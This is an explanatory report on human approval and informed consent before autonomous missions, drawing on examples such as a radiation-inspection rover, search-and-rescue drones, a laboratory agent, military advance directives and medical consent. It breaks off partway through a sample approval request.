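# Human approval and informed consent before an autonomous system's mission

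## What does it mean to approve an autonomous mission before it starts?

Approving an autonomous mission means that a person with the authority to do so allows a machine to begin a task it will carry out largely without human direction. The machine may be a drone searching a river, a rover on Mars or inside a nuclear plant, an underwater vehicle, a laboratory robot, or a software agent working through files and websites. The person reads a plan and either sends it back or accepts it, after which the machine runs for minutes, hours or days. Informed consent is stricter because it also requires that the person was competent, acted voluntarily and understood what mattered to the decision, so a mission can be approved and started without it.

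Engineers faced this problem before present-day AI, in the 1970s with remotely operated undersea manipulators and in the 1980s as computers took over more of the work of flying airliners. Much of the vocabulary comes from those two fields.

### A rover in a nuclear waste store

The basic terms are easiest to define with an example. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that inspects a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. The rover drives between waypoints, takes a radiation reading at each one to help people judge whether the drums are intact, keeps a set distance from the drums, and avoids high-radiation areas if it can. The paper adapts this scenario from earlier simulation work by Wright and colleagues. This report adapts it again for its running example, a patrol of ten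 legs, where a leg is the drive from one waypoint to the next. The number of legs and all other figures for the rover are invented.

A mission is a bounded task that an autonomous system carries out largely without human direction once it has started. In this example, the mission is the patrol, from leaving the dock to returning with the readings. The mission plan consists of the goals, actions, limits and fallback behaviour that people set beforehand. The rover's plan covers which readings to take, the order of the waypoints, a minimum distance of one metre from any drum, and what to do if the battery runs low or something blocks an aisle. The approver is the person whose decision allows the mission to start, such as the shift supervisor.

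An affected person is anyone the mission may harm or impose on, whether or not anyone consulted them. If the rover breaks down between the drums, a technician may have to go in and fetch it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls these people "risk-bearers" and says that those whose autonomy is at stake should have the chance and the information to agree to the system's use or opt out. The supervisor's signature on the plan does not count as the technician's agreement.

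The approval envelope is the set of limits within which an approved system may choose its own actions. The limits can concern place (only certain aisles), time (back within ninety minutes), action (drive and measure, but touch nothing), resources (a set amount of battery) and risk (a maximum chance of a breakdown).

Chemists have already used explicit limits of this kind. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent choose laboratory measurements to find which of 28 reaction wells held the most of a particular dye. The agent used the researcher's requirements to draft limits that specified the objective, metric, instrument method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells. The researcher approved the limits once and separately switched on the agent's power to act. Software refused one injection that the agent requested before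 the switch was on. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

An approved envelope is less binding if it can be changed outside the approval procedure, as happened in the same campaign. About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record. The agent needed only 20 injections in the end.

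### What the machine still decides after launch

An autonomous rover chooses some of its actions during the mission, rather than following a fixed sequence of commands such as driving twelve metres, turning left, and taking a reading. In one case that Luckcuck and colleagues work through, a rover is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when its sensors indicate an obstacle, and the control software redirects it to Waypoint C without an order from a person. In their architecture, engineers write a set of plans before the mission, and a "belief-desire-intention" agent picks one. The agent is a program that turns sensor data into explicit statements about the world and reasons from them. It follows the chosen plan until new information triggers another.

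The approver of such a mission accepts a set of plans and the rule for choosing among them, in circumstances that no one has yet seen. Suppose the rover can take either its usual route or one detour on each of the ten legs. One approval then covers 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible patrols. The supervisor can follow the single patrol in a fixed command list on a map from start to finish, but nobody will do that for 1,024 patrols, so the supervisor has to judge the rule and the boundary instead.

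Predictable commands can still be unsafe. A rover following a fixed list of commands cannot change course, so it may hit a box that someone left in the aisle. The supervisor knows what this rover will attempt but is unsure what it will encounter, whereas with an autonomous rover the supervisor is unsure of both.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes harder cases from search and rescue. In its DroneResponse system, people set goals and permissions, and several drones make their own decisions within them. A drone that spots a possible victim in a river compares the rescue boat's estimated arrival with the time another drone would need to deliver a flotation device, then decides whether to request the delivery. At a high autonomy level, the drone starts tracking as soon as its confidence in the sighting passes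 a threshold, but at a low level it waits for a person to confirm.

Fallback behaviour can also change. Drones commonly return to their launch point when the battery runs low. In a man-overboard scenario from discussions with the US Navy, this function would be disabled automatically for a drone that has found the victim when no other drone or rescue unit is nearby, so that it lands on the water and serves as a beacon. Someone who approved the mission believing that every drone would return would have approved a different mission from the one carried out. These design scenarios were worked out largely with emergency responders, and they are better evidence of which decisions arise than of how well drones make them.

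### Forms of human involvement

Approval beforehand is one of several ways a person can influence what an autonomous system does. The distinctions between them go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles, manipulators and sensors at different degrees of automation. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do one-off underwater jobs by itself. Supervisory control was the practical compromise, in which a person gives instructions and watches while a computer handles the moment-to-moment sensing and moving.

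A manipulator program written at MIT in that period is a small example of the idea. To take a nut off a bolt, the arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the force sensor still registered resistance, the arm went back and turned the nut again. The operator approved the loop without knowing how many turns it would take, and could stop the arm or take over by hand.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's levels for driving automation and AI agents back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. In the version of the scale that textbooks usually print, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. Silence therefore counts as refusal at level five and as permission at level six.

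A single scale of automation doesn't show how automation differs between the parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different degree. The rover's supervisor might approve every change of route but never see the earlier step in which software classified a shadow as an obstacle.

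The two terms for the choice between levels five and six come from cockpit automation. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until a person explicitly agrees. The Airbus A320, an early example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless a person objects, as when a flight management computer flies the whole programmed route and the crew steps in only to change it.

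Human-factors researchers liked management by consent because it kept pilots aware of what the aircraft was about to do, but they worried that pilots would come to agree without much thought. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) later found that pilots often missed conflicts in the actions awaiting their agreement. Under management by exception, the person has to decide when to object. An early objection may stop something that would have resolved itself, while a late one leaves little time to fix the problem. Dekker and Woods studied this difficulty in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* by presenting controllers, pilots and dispatchers with the rules of a future air traffic system in which aircraft chose more of their own paths.

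The forms differ most plainly in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of involvement | In the waste store | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | An operator steers the rover with a joystick | The rover stands still |
| Management by consent | The supervisor releases the patrol, or each leg of it | The rover waits |
| Management by exception | The rover announces a detour and takes it after thirty seconds unless the supervisor objects | The rover takes the detour |
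| Monitoring with a power to stop | The supervisor watches a camera feed with a stop button to hand | The patrol runs on |
| Review afterwards | An inspector reads the log the next morning | Any mistake goes unnoticed |

Approving a mission before it starts is a form of management by consent in which the human usually consents once, to the whole task. The A320's pilot consented when the descent was due, knowing the current weather and traffic, whereas the rover's supervisor consents at the dock to a leg that may begin an hour later.

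Most real arrangements mix these forms. The laboratory agent ran under a single consent, with an emergency stop available throughout and a log for later review. But the person holding the stop button may not be in a good position to use it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Watching a rover that seldom goes wrong fits that description.

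In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), a language model drafts a plan for a group of drones, and none of them fly until the operator confirms it. If the operator rejects the plan, perhaps because of a gust of wind that the model had no data on, the correction becomes a high-priority constraint on the next draft. Once the operator confirms, the software sends the machine instructions unchanged to the drones or the simulator. This prevents the model from introducing new errors after confirmation, but the drones will still carry out any mistake the operator overlooked, so the paper goes too far in claiming that this step completely removes the risk of errors from the language model during execution.

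*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for software agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver during the work, for permission in specified risky situations. This role is narrower than approving a whole mission before it starts, so the term "approver" can mislead. The paper's distinction between autonomy and capability is more useful for missions. It treats autonomy as a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action.

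### Why approval often comes early

If a machine can request approval before every action, requesting it only once needs a justification, and the clearest is distance. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that asked someone on Earth how to handle each obstacle would lose much of its working day. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) concluded that onboard planning, scheduling and choice of scientific targets will require changes to the processes, practices and tools of mission operations. It developed a case study around giving ground staff and onboard algorithms a common model.

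According to *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), operators who delegate decisions to a spacecraft will know less about its state while the plan runs, so they must think through many combinations of resources and conditions beforehand. The paper contrasts such missions with cars whose drivers can take over at any time, medical software whose findings a person confirms, and robot vacuum cleaners, whose mistakes do little harm.

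Contact can also fail altogether. Radio carries poorly through seawater, and the thick walls of a waste store may block it too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into autonomous systems, treats an approved military mission plan as a legal instrument. Under this proposal, the authority for a mission would end at the plan's limits while the system is out of contact, so that losing contact never widens what the machine may do.

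Speed raises a different problem. The same proposal would apply the commander's judgement to each engagement before the system acts, at the speed of the system. To work that fast, software has to match each case to a judgement the commander made earlier about a class of cases, without having seen the particular target.

The number of drones also matters. In the river search, one drone commander supervises several drones, confirms a sighting and recalls the aircraft no longer needed. If eight drones each needed a decision every two minutes, the commander would face one every fifteen seconds on average. Setting permissions before take-off reduces the number of decisions during the mission, but it means deciding with less information.

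These pressures may all be absent. With a good radio link and a single slow rover, the supervisor could approve each of the ten legs separately. The supervisor might still sensibly choose to give a single approval at the dock for convenience, but distance and speed would not justify it.

### Understanding, safety and responsibility

Whether the approver understood the mission plan, whether the mission is safe, and who answers for it if something goes wrong are separate questions, though a signature on the plan can seem to settle all three. The rover's supervisor may understand the whole plan, including the one-metre rule, but the patrol is still unsafe if a drum stands where the map shows open floor. Another supervisor may approve the plan without reading it, and the rover may still return without incident because the engineers worked carefully and the map was right.

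Responsibility for a mission does not simply follow from understanding the plan or from the plan being sound. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the record would name the approving officer as the person who set the mission's scope, even if the officer had not understood the plan or the plan was unsound. The record leaves open what the engineer who wrote the detour rule, or whoever maintained the map, should be responsible for.

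Fixing one of these problems would not have fixed the other. An accurate map would have protected the drum that was missing from it, and a clearer account of the plan might have helped the supervisor who clicked through.

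## When does an approval count as informed consent?

The conditions of informed consent come from medical ethics, where they were developed for patients and research participants. They cover the person's competence, free choice and understanding, what she has been told, and whether she means to give permission. The supervisor at the waste store may meet only some of them.

### The conditions in medicine

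The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on people, made a research participant's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Over the twentieth century, the same idea replaced the older practice of leaving treatment decisions to doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven reasons philosophers have given for requiring consent, including protection from harm, prevention of abuse and public trust. Since the 1970s, the most influential has been autonomy, meaning a person's control over her own decisions.

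The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp give a standard statement of that view in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). On their account, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is not under someone else's control. Informed consent is an autonomous action in which a patient authorises a doctor to treat her or a researcher to study her. Her understanding and freedom need only be substantial, since hardly anyone has either completely. Competence is the "gatekeeping" concept that determines whose decisions others have to respect.

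Beauchamp and James Childress take a similar view in their widely used textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They compare the autonomous person to an independent government managing its own territory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that control by others and a poor understanding of the basic risks both hinder autonomous choice. The Encyclopedia.com article *Informed Consent* divides the requirements into disclosure, comprehension, freedom from influence, competence and authorisation.

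Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish two senses of informed consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the eighth chapter of their book: autonomous authorisation, and consent that satisfies an institution's rules. A patient who signs the right form after the right briefing has given the second kind, even if she understood none of it. According to *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation*, critics call informed consent a legal fiction because the law treats anyone who gave legally valid consent as having decided autonomously, whether or not they did. A signed mission plan has the same weakness as evidence, because it shows that the organisation completed its procedure but not whether the supervisor decided autonomously.

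### The supervisor's signature

Disclosure is the easiest condition to check, and sometimes it is unnecessary. A doctor who specialises in her own disease can consent without having it explained to her, and the engineer who wrote the rover's detour rule could approve a patrol without a briefing. Gaps in knowledge don't rule out consent either, provided they are acknowledged. *What does "informed consent" mean?*, a teaching card on military ethics made with the UK defence laboratory Dstl, notes that patients can agree to a new therapy if they know that it has unknowns. Secrecy is a harder problem in the armed forces, because details of a technology may be restricted. The card recommends informing people by default and withholding information only for a strong reason.

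Making sure that people understand information is harder than disclosing it. Many participants in clinical trials overestimate the benefit to themselves even after a plain explanation, and a form that lists every serious risk can be too long for anyone to take in. Clinicians often check understanding by asking patients to repeat the content back. Before approving the mission, the supervisor could likewise describe what the rover will do if a box blocks the third aisle.

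A supervisor might be given a clear briefing and not listen to it. Philosophers disagree about whether a patient who does the same has consented to treatment. Faden and Beauchamp's theory implies that a patient who failed to understand gave no autonomous authorisation. Sreenivasan and others answer that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so the patient's own neglect does not undo her consent. The second view seems reasonable for a patient, who will bear most of the consequences of her inattention, but it is much less convincing for the supervisor, whose inattention may affect the technician who has to fetch the rover.

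Competence depends on the decision. Someone may be competent to agree to a vaccination but not to complex surgery. Similarly, a supervisor may be able to judge a fixed route on a map but not a rule that allows 1,024 patrols. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would require military commanders of autonomous systems to reason about probabilities and hypothetical situations, and to know how the machine reasons and what makes it halt. An adult of sound mind could lack all of these skills, so the medical presumption that adults are competent does not apply here.

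Consent may not be voluntary when an employee or soldier signs under orders. The military card compares several kinds of pressure. A gangster's threat clearly invalidates consent, but an employee told "do this project or you're fired" may still be able to decide. According to the card, nobody has drawn the line between these cases well, and service members may also agree to please a commander or their colleagues.

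When someone is ordered to approve a mission, it matters what exactly the person is ordered to do. A manager may order the supervisor to read the plan and decide on it, which is ordinary work and leaves the decision with the supervisor. If the manager orders her to sign because the patrol leaves at nine, the manager has made the decision and the supervisor's signature only records it. The same is true of a junior officer whose refusal would change nothing. The form may satisfy the organisation's rules in all these cases, but it can express the signer's own authorisation only when the decision is left to the signer. Devitt holds that a commander who acts under coercion or on selectively partial information lacks the autonomy that moral responsibility requires.

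The last condition is authorisation, the act of giving permission. A supervisor who initials the plan only to confirm that it arrived, or clicks a box only to clear it from the screen, has not authorised anything. The supervisor must also have the authority to give permission. Her employer can give her authority over the rover and the store, but not over the technician's body.

### Accepting a risk and bearing it

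In the basic case of consent, one person lets another do something to her, as when a patient permits a surgeon to cut her. The rover does nothing to the supervisor, who stays in the control room. Even if her approval meets all five conditions, it differs in structure from the patient's consent because she accepts responsibility for a risk that falls mainly on someone else.

Consent makes a moral difference because it waives a protection that the person already has. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes a "perimeter of rights" around each person, which she can relax for a specific action in a limited way. The supervisor can relax only her own perimeter, so however well she understands the plan, she cannot waive the technician's protection against radiation. If the plan relies on his going in after a breakdown, somebody has to ask him,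 and the pressures of rank and employment then bear on his answer too.

Medicine allows a proxy to consent for a patient who lacks capacity. The technician is an adult who can decide for himself, so this exception does not apply to him.

A mission can be justified without the consent of everyone it might affect. A search team could not ask every person along a riverbank before launching its drones, and trying to would delay help for a drowning person. Low risk, urgent need or legal authority may justify the flight. It is better to give such reasons openly than to claim that the people on the bank agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about countries that take organs from the dead unless the person objected while alive. Such a policy could be right because it benefits recipients, without presuming that the dead person consented.

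Robotic surgery can involve both approval and consent. Most surgical robots move only as the surgeon moves the controls, but some orthopaedic systems resemble an autonomous mission. Software plans the bone cuts from a scan, the surgeon corrects and approves the plan, and the machine mills the bone as planned. The surgeon decides whether the plan is medically sound, but the patient decides whether anyone may carry it out on her, and she can refuse even an excellent plan. If the surgeon later adjusts a cut by one degree, he can usually approve the new plan without going back to her, but he must go back to her if he decides to replace the whole knee joint rather than half of it.

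Organisations can focus on the professional's decision and overlook the patient's. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that a clinician who reviews and endorses an AI output remains accountable for it, and that the patient has a separate right to know about the system, refuse it or ask for human review. In the Tanzanian tuberculosis screening they describe, software can classify chest X-rays with no trained reader on site, and nobody tells the patients. Their account draws on validation studies and deployment guides, not a survey of patients, so it is better evidence of how health services designed the screening than of what patients knew.

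### What the description leaves out

A surgeon and a patient may both agree to "the operation" and mean different things by it. *Patients' Consent to Operations*, a report from 1896, concerns a woman who sued her surgeon, Dr Cullingworth, for removing both of her ovaries. She said she had agreed to the removal of the one known to be diseased. He said she had left the decision to him and that the second removal was necessary. The surgeon won. The report supports the verdict and notes that a surgeon often cannot tell the condition of the organs until he has opened the patient. An autonomous system is in much the same position when it meets something unexpected partway through its mission.

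*Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) explains why such disputes are hard to avoid. Consent is a propositional attitude, like belief, so its object is always a particular description of what will happen, and a person can accept one description of an event without accepting another. A supervisor may agree that the rover can use the service aisle after six. If a cleaner is working there at that time, the supervisor has not thereby agreed that the rover can drive where the cleaner is working, even though both descriptions are of the same drive.

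According to O'Neill, consenting to a proposal does not mean consenting to its logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific aspects. In her example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without knowing what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. All three gaps appear if the supervisor approves the plan "inspect the drums and return by the best available route". The plan logically implies that the rover may take the aisle with the leaking drum. As a causal consequence, the rover's wheels may carry contamination into a clean area. The plan also omits specific facts, such as that the rover will reach the loading door during the shift change. The supervisor approved an accurate plan but could learn almost nothing from it about what she would have wanted to stop.

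Taken to its limit, the argument seems to rule out full consent to anything, because every description leaves something out. O'Neill accepts this conclusion. Her later article, *Some limits of informed consent* (O'Neill, 2003), calls "complete, wholly specific consent" an illusion and recommends consent procedures as an assurance against deception and coercion. It proposes instead that people control how much information they receive and have a chance to withdraw consent they have already given. In her view, longer forms would not help, since people already face more fine print than they have time for.

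A more practical test is whether the missing detail would have changed the decision. Devitt applies a similar test to advance medical directives, which become less valid if poor information led the person to choose something she would otherwise have refused. The test also suggests that a general plan should include specific commitments. "The rover will stay at least one metre from every drum" is true of all 1,024 patrols, so the supervisor can agree to it without imagining each one. "The best available route" is equally general, but too vague to give her anything specific to refuse.

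Ordinary people are more forgiving of vague descriptions than O'Neill is. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), about 220 people rated a woman's consent to donate her eggs on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.49 when she had specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had none. Participants thought the broad consent was weaker but still valid. However, the eggs were already in storage, so she faced no new physical danger, and people might be stricter about a plan that could injure someone.

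O'Neill is also suspicious of consent inferred from silence, which management by exception relies on. Someone who does not object may have missed the announcement, misunderstood it, or feared the consequences of speaking up. Silence can still express consent where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and holds still. If the rover announces a detour and waits thirty seconds, the supervisor's silence expresses consent only if she knows the rule and saw the message.

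### Advance control directives

Some autonomous systems act too fast for a person to follow, as in cyber defence. Others, such as an underwater vehicle crossing an ocean, do so little for so long that a person's attention fails. A swarm does too many things at once. In each case a commander cannot make a considered decision at the moment of action, so Devitt asks whether the commander could make it beforehand, in a binding document.

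Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Such directives emerged in the 1970s so that people could refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. Devitt is interested in three features: the directive is valid when the patient makes it and guides other people's actions later; those actions may involve suffering or death; and the person who made the decision is responsible for the outcome.

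The military version would begin with the commander learning the system through training, exercises and trials. A team that includes lawyers, engineers and operational experts would then work through simulated scenarios with the commander, slowing down a cyber engagement or speeding up an ocean crossing to a human pace. In these rehearsals, the commander would decide what the system may do, what it must not do and which conditions trigger each action. The commander should also decide in advance about omissions, such as whether an uncrewed vessel should pass a stranded ship or stop to help and give away its position.

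The signed directive would describe the machine, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the types of mission it may carry out. It would state the legal obligations and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates nearby. It would also cover safety procedures, arrangements for recovering a damaged machine, and records for later review. Once out of contact, the system would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, act within the permitted limits and log what it did. The commander would use the log when preparing the next directive.

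Devitt wants this procedure to ensure that an identifiable person makes a careful decision and can bear moral and legal responsibility for what follows. She also hopes it would spare commanders some moral injury, the psychological harm of taking part in something they believe was wrong. Her examples range from robots that search tunnels for trapped miners to torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons ought to have such a directive, but she does not argue that autonomous weapons are justified.

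She acknowledges that advance care directives, her model, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover them. People can at least restrict a machine to the functions they have planned for, and the machine will not later reject the agreement. This second advantage is also a drawback. Doctors and relatives who read a directive can recognise that the patient never foresaw her present situation, but a machine that compares its sensor data with stored scenarios may find a match where a person would have seen that something was wrong. Also, a commander who has lost contact with the machine cannot revoke the approval, while a patient who is still competent can revoke her directive.

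Devitt raises the objection that the commander, unlike the patient, is in no physical danger. She replies that responsibility and moral injury still give the commander something to lose. This may be a good answer to the worry that commanders will not take the process seriously, but it does not address the larger difference that a patient directs treatment of her own body while a commander directs force against other people. The patient's directive can make an intervention permissible because she waives her own protection. The people in the torpedo's path have not waived theirs, and the commander cannot waive it for them, however well prepared. Only the law and ethics of war can make the attack permissible.

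The analogy therefore supports part of the proposal. Medicine has experience, useful to commanders, in judging whether someone had enough information, time and freedom when deciding about a future event. But an advance control directive is best understood as a carefully prepared approval. It would be closer to consent if the person giving the instructions also bore the risk, as when a disabled man tells his care robot how to lift him.

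### Can people understand the robot in front of them?

Disclosure would not help that man if the robot's manner kept misleading him about what it was. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general problem with social robots, which use faces, gestures and speech to make people respond as they would to a living being. The response draws on instincts already visible in infants, so it may persist in someone who knows that the robot feels nothing. The robot's appearance may also hide what it can do. For example, it may close its eyes but keep recording through a camera elsewhere on its body. The paper calls the match between appearance and capability "design congruence", and the match between the user's understanding and the facts "perceptual congruence". It argues that every social robot falls short on both.

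Their second worry is about free choice. In one experiment they cite, researchers told participants they could stop a tedious task at any time. When participants tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said afterwards that they went along because they thought the robot could not respond to anything new, so they were treating it as both a social superior and a rigid machine.

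This is reasonable evidence that robots can pressure people, but weaker evidence that people cannot understand them, because someone may understand a persuasive salesman and still give in. Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that many studies in this area use staged behaviour that no real robot could produce. The argument has less force for the waste-store rover, which has no face and whose supervisor reads the plan at a desk. It has more force for a patient or an elderly resident living with a friendly machine, who is often the affected person as well. Berzuk and colleagues advise designers to make the deception as obvious as possible and to confine it to matters that have little effect on the person's decision.

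A patient may also understand one robot well and know nothing about the others it works with. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) argues that consent weakens as robots pass tasks to one another. In its hospital example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a nursing robot. The nursing robot assigns the delivery of her medicine to a pharmacy robot, which assigns a bedside robot to give it to her. Hours may have passed since the patient agreed, and the bedside robot has no access to what she said or the conditions she attached. Haklidir gives four reasons for concern: physical acts may be irreversible, consent goes out of date, later robots lose its context, and vague wording becomes vaguer with each handover.

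He combines these into a score between 0 and 1, and the system must ask again if the score exceeds 0.45. For the medicine, he rates irreversibility at 0.6 and ambiguity at 0.3. Three hours out of a permitted eight gives 0.375, and a chain length of three out of five gives 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 on irreversibility and 0.2 on each of the others, the score is 0.495, so the bedside robot asks the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead.

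Haklidir chose the numbers for illustration and has not built or tested the system. The numbers also show a problem with adding the factors together. If the robot had brought the medicine after one hour instead of three, the score would have been 0.445, which alone would have let the robot proceed. But the patient had agreed to daily care, and faster delivery would not make that an agreement to take a drug. On O'Neill's argument, her consent did not weaken along the chain, because it had never covered the medicine. A separate check in Haklidir's design comes closer to this argument by comparing each action with a list of those the person authorised. Bringing the medicine would fail that check however quickly the robot did it.

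He also requires fresh consent for any irreversible act, whatever the score. In his household example, a resident tells a robot to "keep the house tidy". When the robots it directs are about to throw away expired food, the system stops them and shows the resident a list of the items.

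## What should the approver be told before the mission?

The household robots in Haklidir's example can wait for the resident's answer, but an undersea vehicle may have no way to ask. Even with a radio link, explanations during the mission take up attention that the autonomy was meant to save. If the rover in the waste store explained every turn, the supervisor would spend the patrol reading, which would be almost as much work as steering the rover herself.

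One approach in human-factors research, displaced transparency, moves the explanation to a time when people have attention to spare. Before the mission they review the plan, including the points where it can branch, and afterwards they review what the machine did and why. Suppose a supervisor knows that the rover should reach the fifth waypoint after about forty minutes, and that it turns back if its battery falls below 30 per cent. Half an hour into the patrol, with no signal, she still knows roughly where it is, why it is there and what it will do next. If a message gets through, "battery, returning" is enough for her, whereas a colleague who had not seen the plan would need several sentences.

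Human teams already work this way. Crews that have trained together often talk less during the job. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis of 46 samples found that debriefings improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. This evidence is about people learning from people, so it supports the same approach for machines only by analogy.

A supervisor who relies on the plan is only predicting what the rover is doing. If it has been stuck at the second waypoint for twenty minutes, she will still believe it is near the fourth until she receives a message or the rover misses its return time. A planning session covers only the contingencies somebody thought of, and people may forget even those on a voyage of several weeks. A debriefing can improve next week's patrol, but it comes too late to protect a technician who received a radiation dose today. The supervisor therefore still needs an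 alarm during the mission, and the briefing has to contain most of what she would otherwise have learned while it was under way.

### Intentions, reasons and expectations

The US Army Research Laboratory developed a widely used model of what such a briefing might contain. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as the quality of an interface that helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next.

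Their model has three corresponding levels of information. The first covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. The second covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The third covers the outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. For the rover, the first level would include the ten legs and the aisles they use, the second the reason for avoiding one aisle, and the third the expected return time and the chance of finishing.

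Endsley's levels build on one another, but an interface can leave out one of Chen's. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the likely result. A supervisor at the dock is seldom so rushed, and seeing the planner's reasons often lets her correct the plan. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an update of the model, describes an agent that plans around three constraints. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one of them. In the waste store, the planner may take a long route to avoid the third aisle because its records show a leaking drum there. If the supervisor is shown that reason and knows that a crew removed the drum this morning, she can send the plan back.

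This information is meant to match the operator's trust to the system's reliability, so a good briefing on an unreliable rover should make the supervisor trust it less. Chen and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of her decision. She may accept a good plan, accept a bad one, wrongly override a good one, properly correct a bad one, or rightly reject a bad one but make a bad change. For example, she might move the rover out of the cleaners' way and onto a ramp it cannot climb. To avoid that mistake, she needs to know the planner's constraints as well as its route. Experiments have mostly found that operators decide better with this kind of information, though *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reports mixed results for displays of uncertainty.

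The model is less complete for approval than for supervision because it covers what the agent can report about itself. The agent's predictions reflect the uncertainties that engineers built into it, so if a drum is missing from the map, the rover's stated uncertainty will not include the chance of hitting it. The model also leaves out who would have to go in if the rover broke down.

### Choosing the contents

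Agrawal and colleagues start from the decisions in a mission. They wrote questions to help designers work out how emergency responders and drones should share the work. The questions assume that a drone has roles, such as searching or tracking, and that in each role it makes decisions for itself, using the information it has and checking whether it has permission. For any such decision, the operator should be able to learn what information the drone had, what it decided and why. An operator who disagrees can watch the drone more closely, temporarily reduce its autonomy, or have engineers retrain its vision model for future missions.

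Under this model, the supervisor should ask the rover's engineers before launch which decisions the rover will make alone, what information it will use for each, and who can change its permissions. She should also ask herself what she would do if she disliked one of the answers. She has more choices before launch than she will have later, since she can refuse the mission, narrow it, postpone it or order another check. The test already applied to consent, whether a missing detail would have changed the decision, therefore also works for the approval request, which should include any detail that could lead her to do one of these things.

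Eleven items pass the test. The goal lets the approver judge whether the mission is worth doing today. If the goal is to confirm yesterday's odd reading from one drum, she may send the rover only to that drum. The actions and limits show her who might be in the way. If the plan uses the service aisle after six, she can keep the cleaners out or remove the aisle from the plan. The assumptions let her correct the plan with information the planner lacks, as with the drum that had already gone.

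The expected results help the approver compare the patrol with leaving the job undone, but she also needs to know how the patrol could fail. Two plans may each have a 90 per cent chance of completion, but failure usually means the rover returns early under the first and gets stuck between the drums under the second. She might approve the first at once and the second only after asking the technician whether he would go in to retrieve it. She also needs to know which steps are irreversible, because she cannot correct them later. A drone with one flotation device can drop it only once, so a commander may keep that decision for herself while delegating the search.

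Seeing the rejected alternatives lets the approver check whether the planner made a trade-off that they would have made differently. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display designed at the German Aerospace Center for fighter pilots who manage several drones. If a new missile battery makes the current plan for attacking an airfield unworkable, the display shows two replacement plans side by side. One may be more successful at its tasks but lose more drones than the other. Software can estimate task success and drone losses, but the pilot has to decide how many drones the target is worth.

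The supervisor has to plan around the fallback behaviour and re-approval triggers. If the rover returns to the dock when it runs into trouble, somebody has to keep the dock clear. If it may need a new decision from her at any time in the next ninety minutes, she should not approve the mission just before a meeting. She should also be told what nobody has checked, so that she can have it checked. This item is probably the easiest to omit, because software that generates an explanation from a model of the mission can only list what the model contains, so a person usually has to write it.

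### The rover's approval request

The request below puts the eleven items on one page, with invented figures.

| Patrol of the drum store | Tuesday, 09:00 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Measure radiation at every waypoint so that staff can judge whether the drums are intact. |
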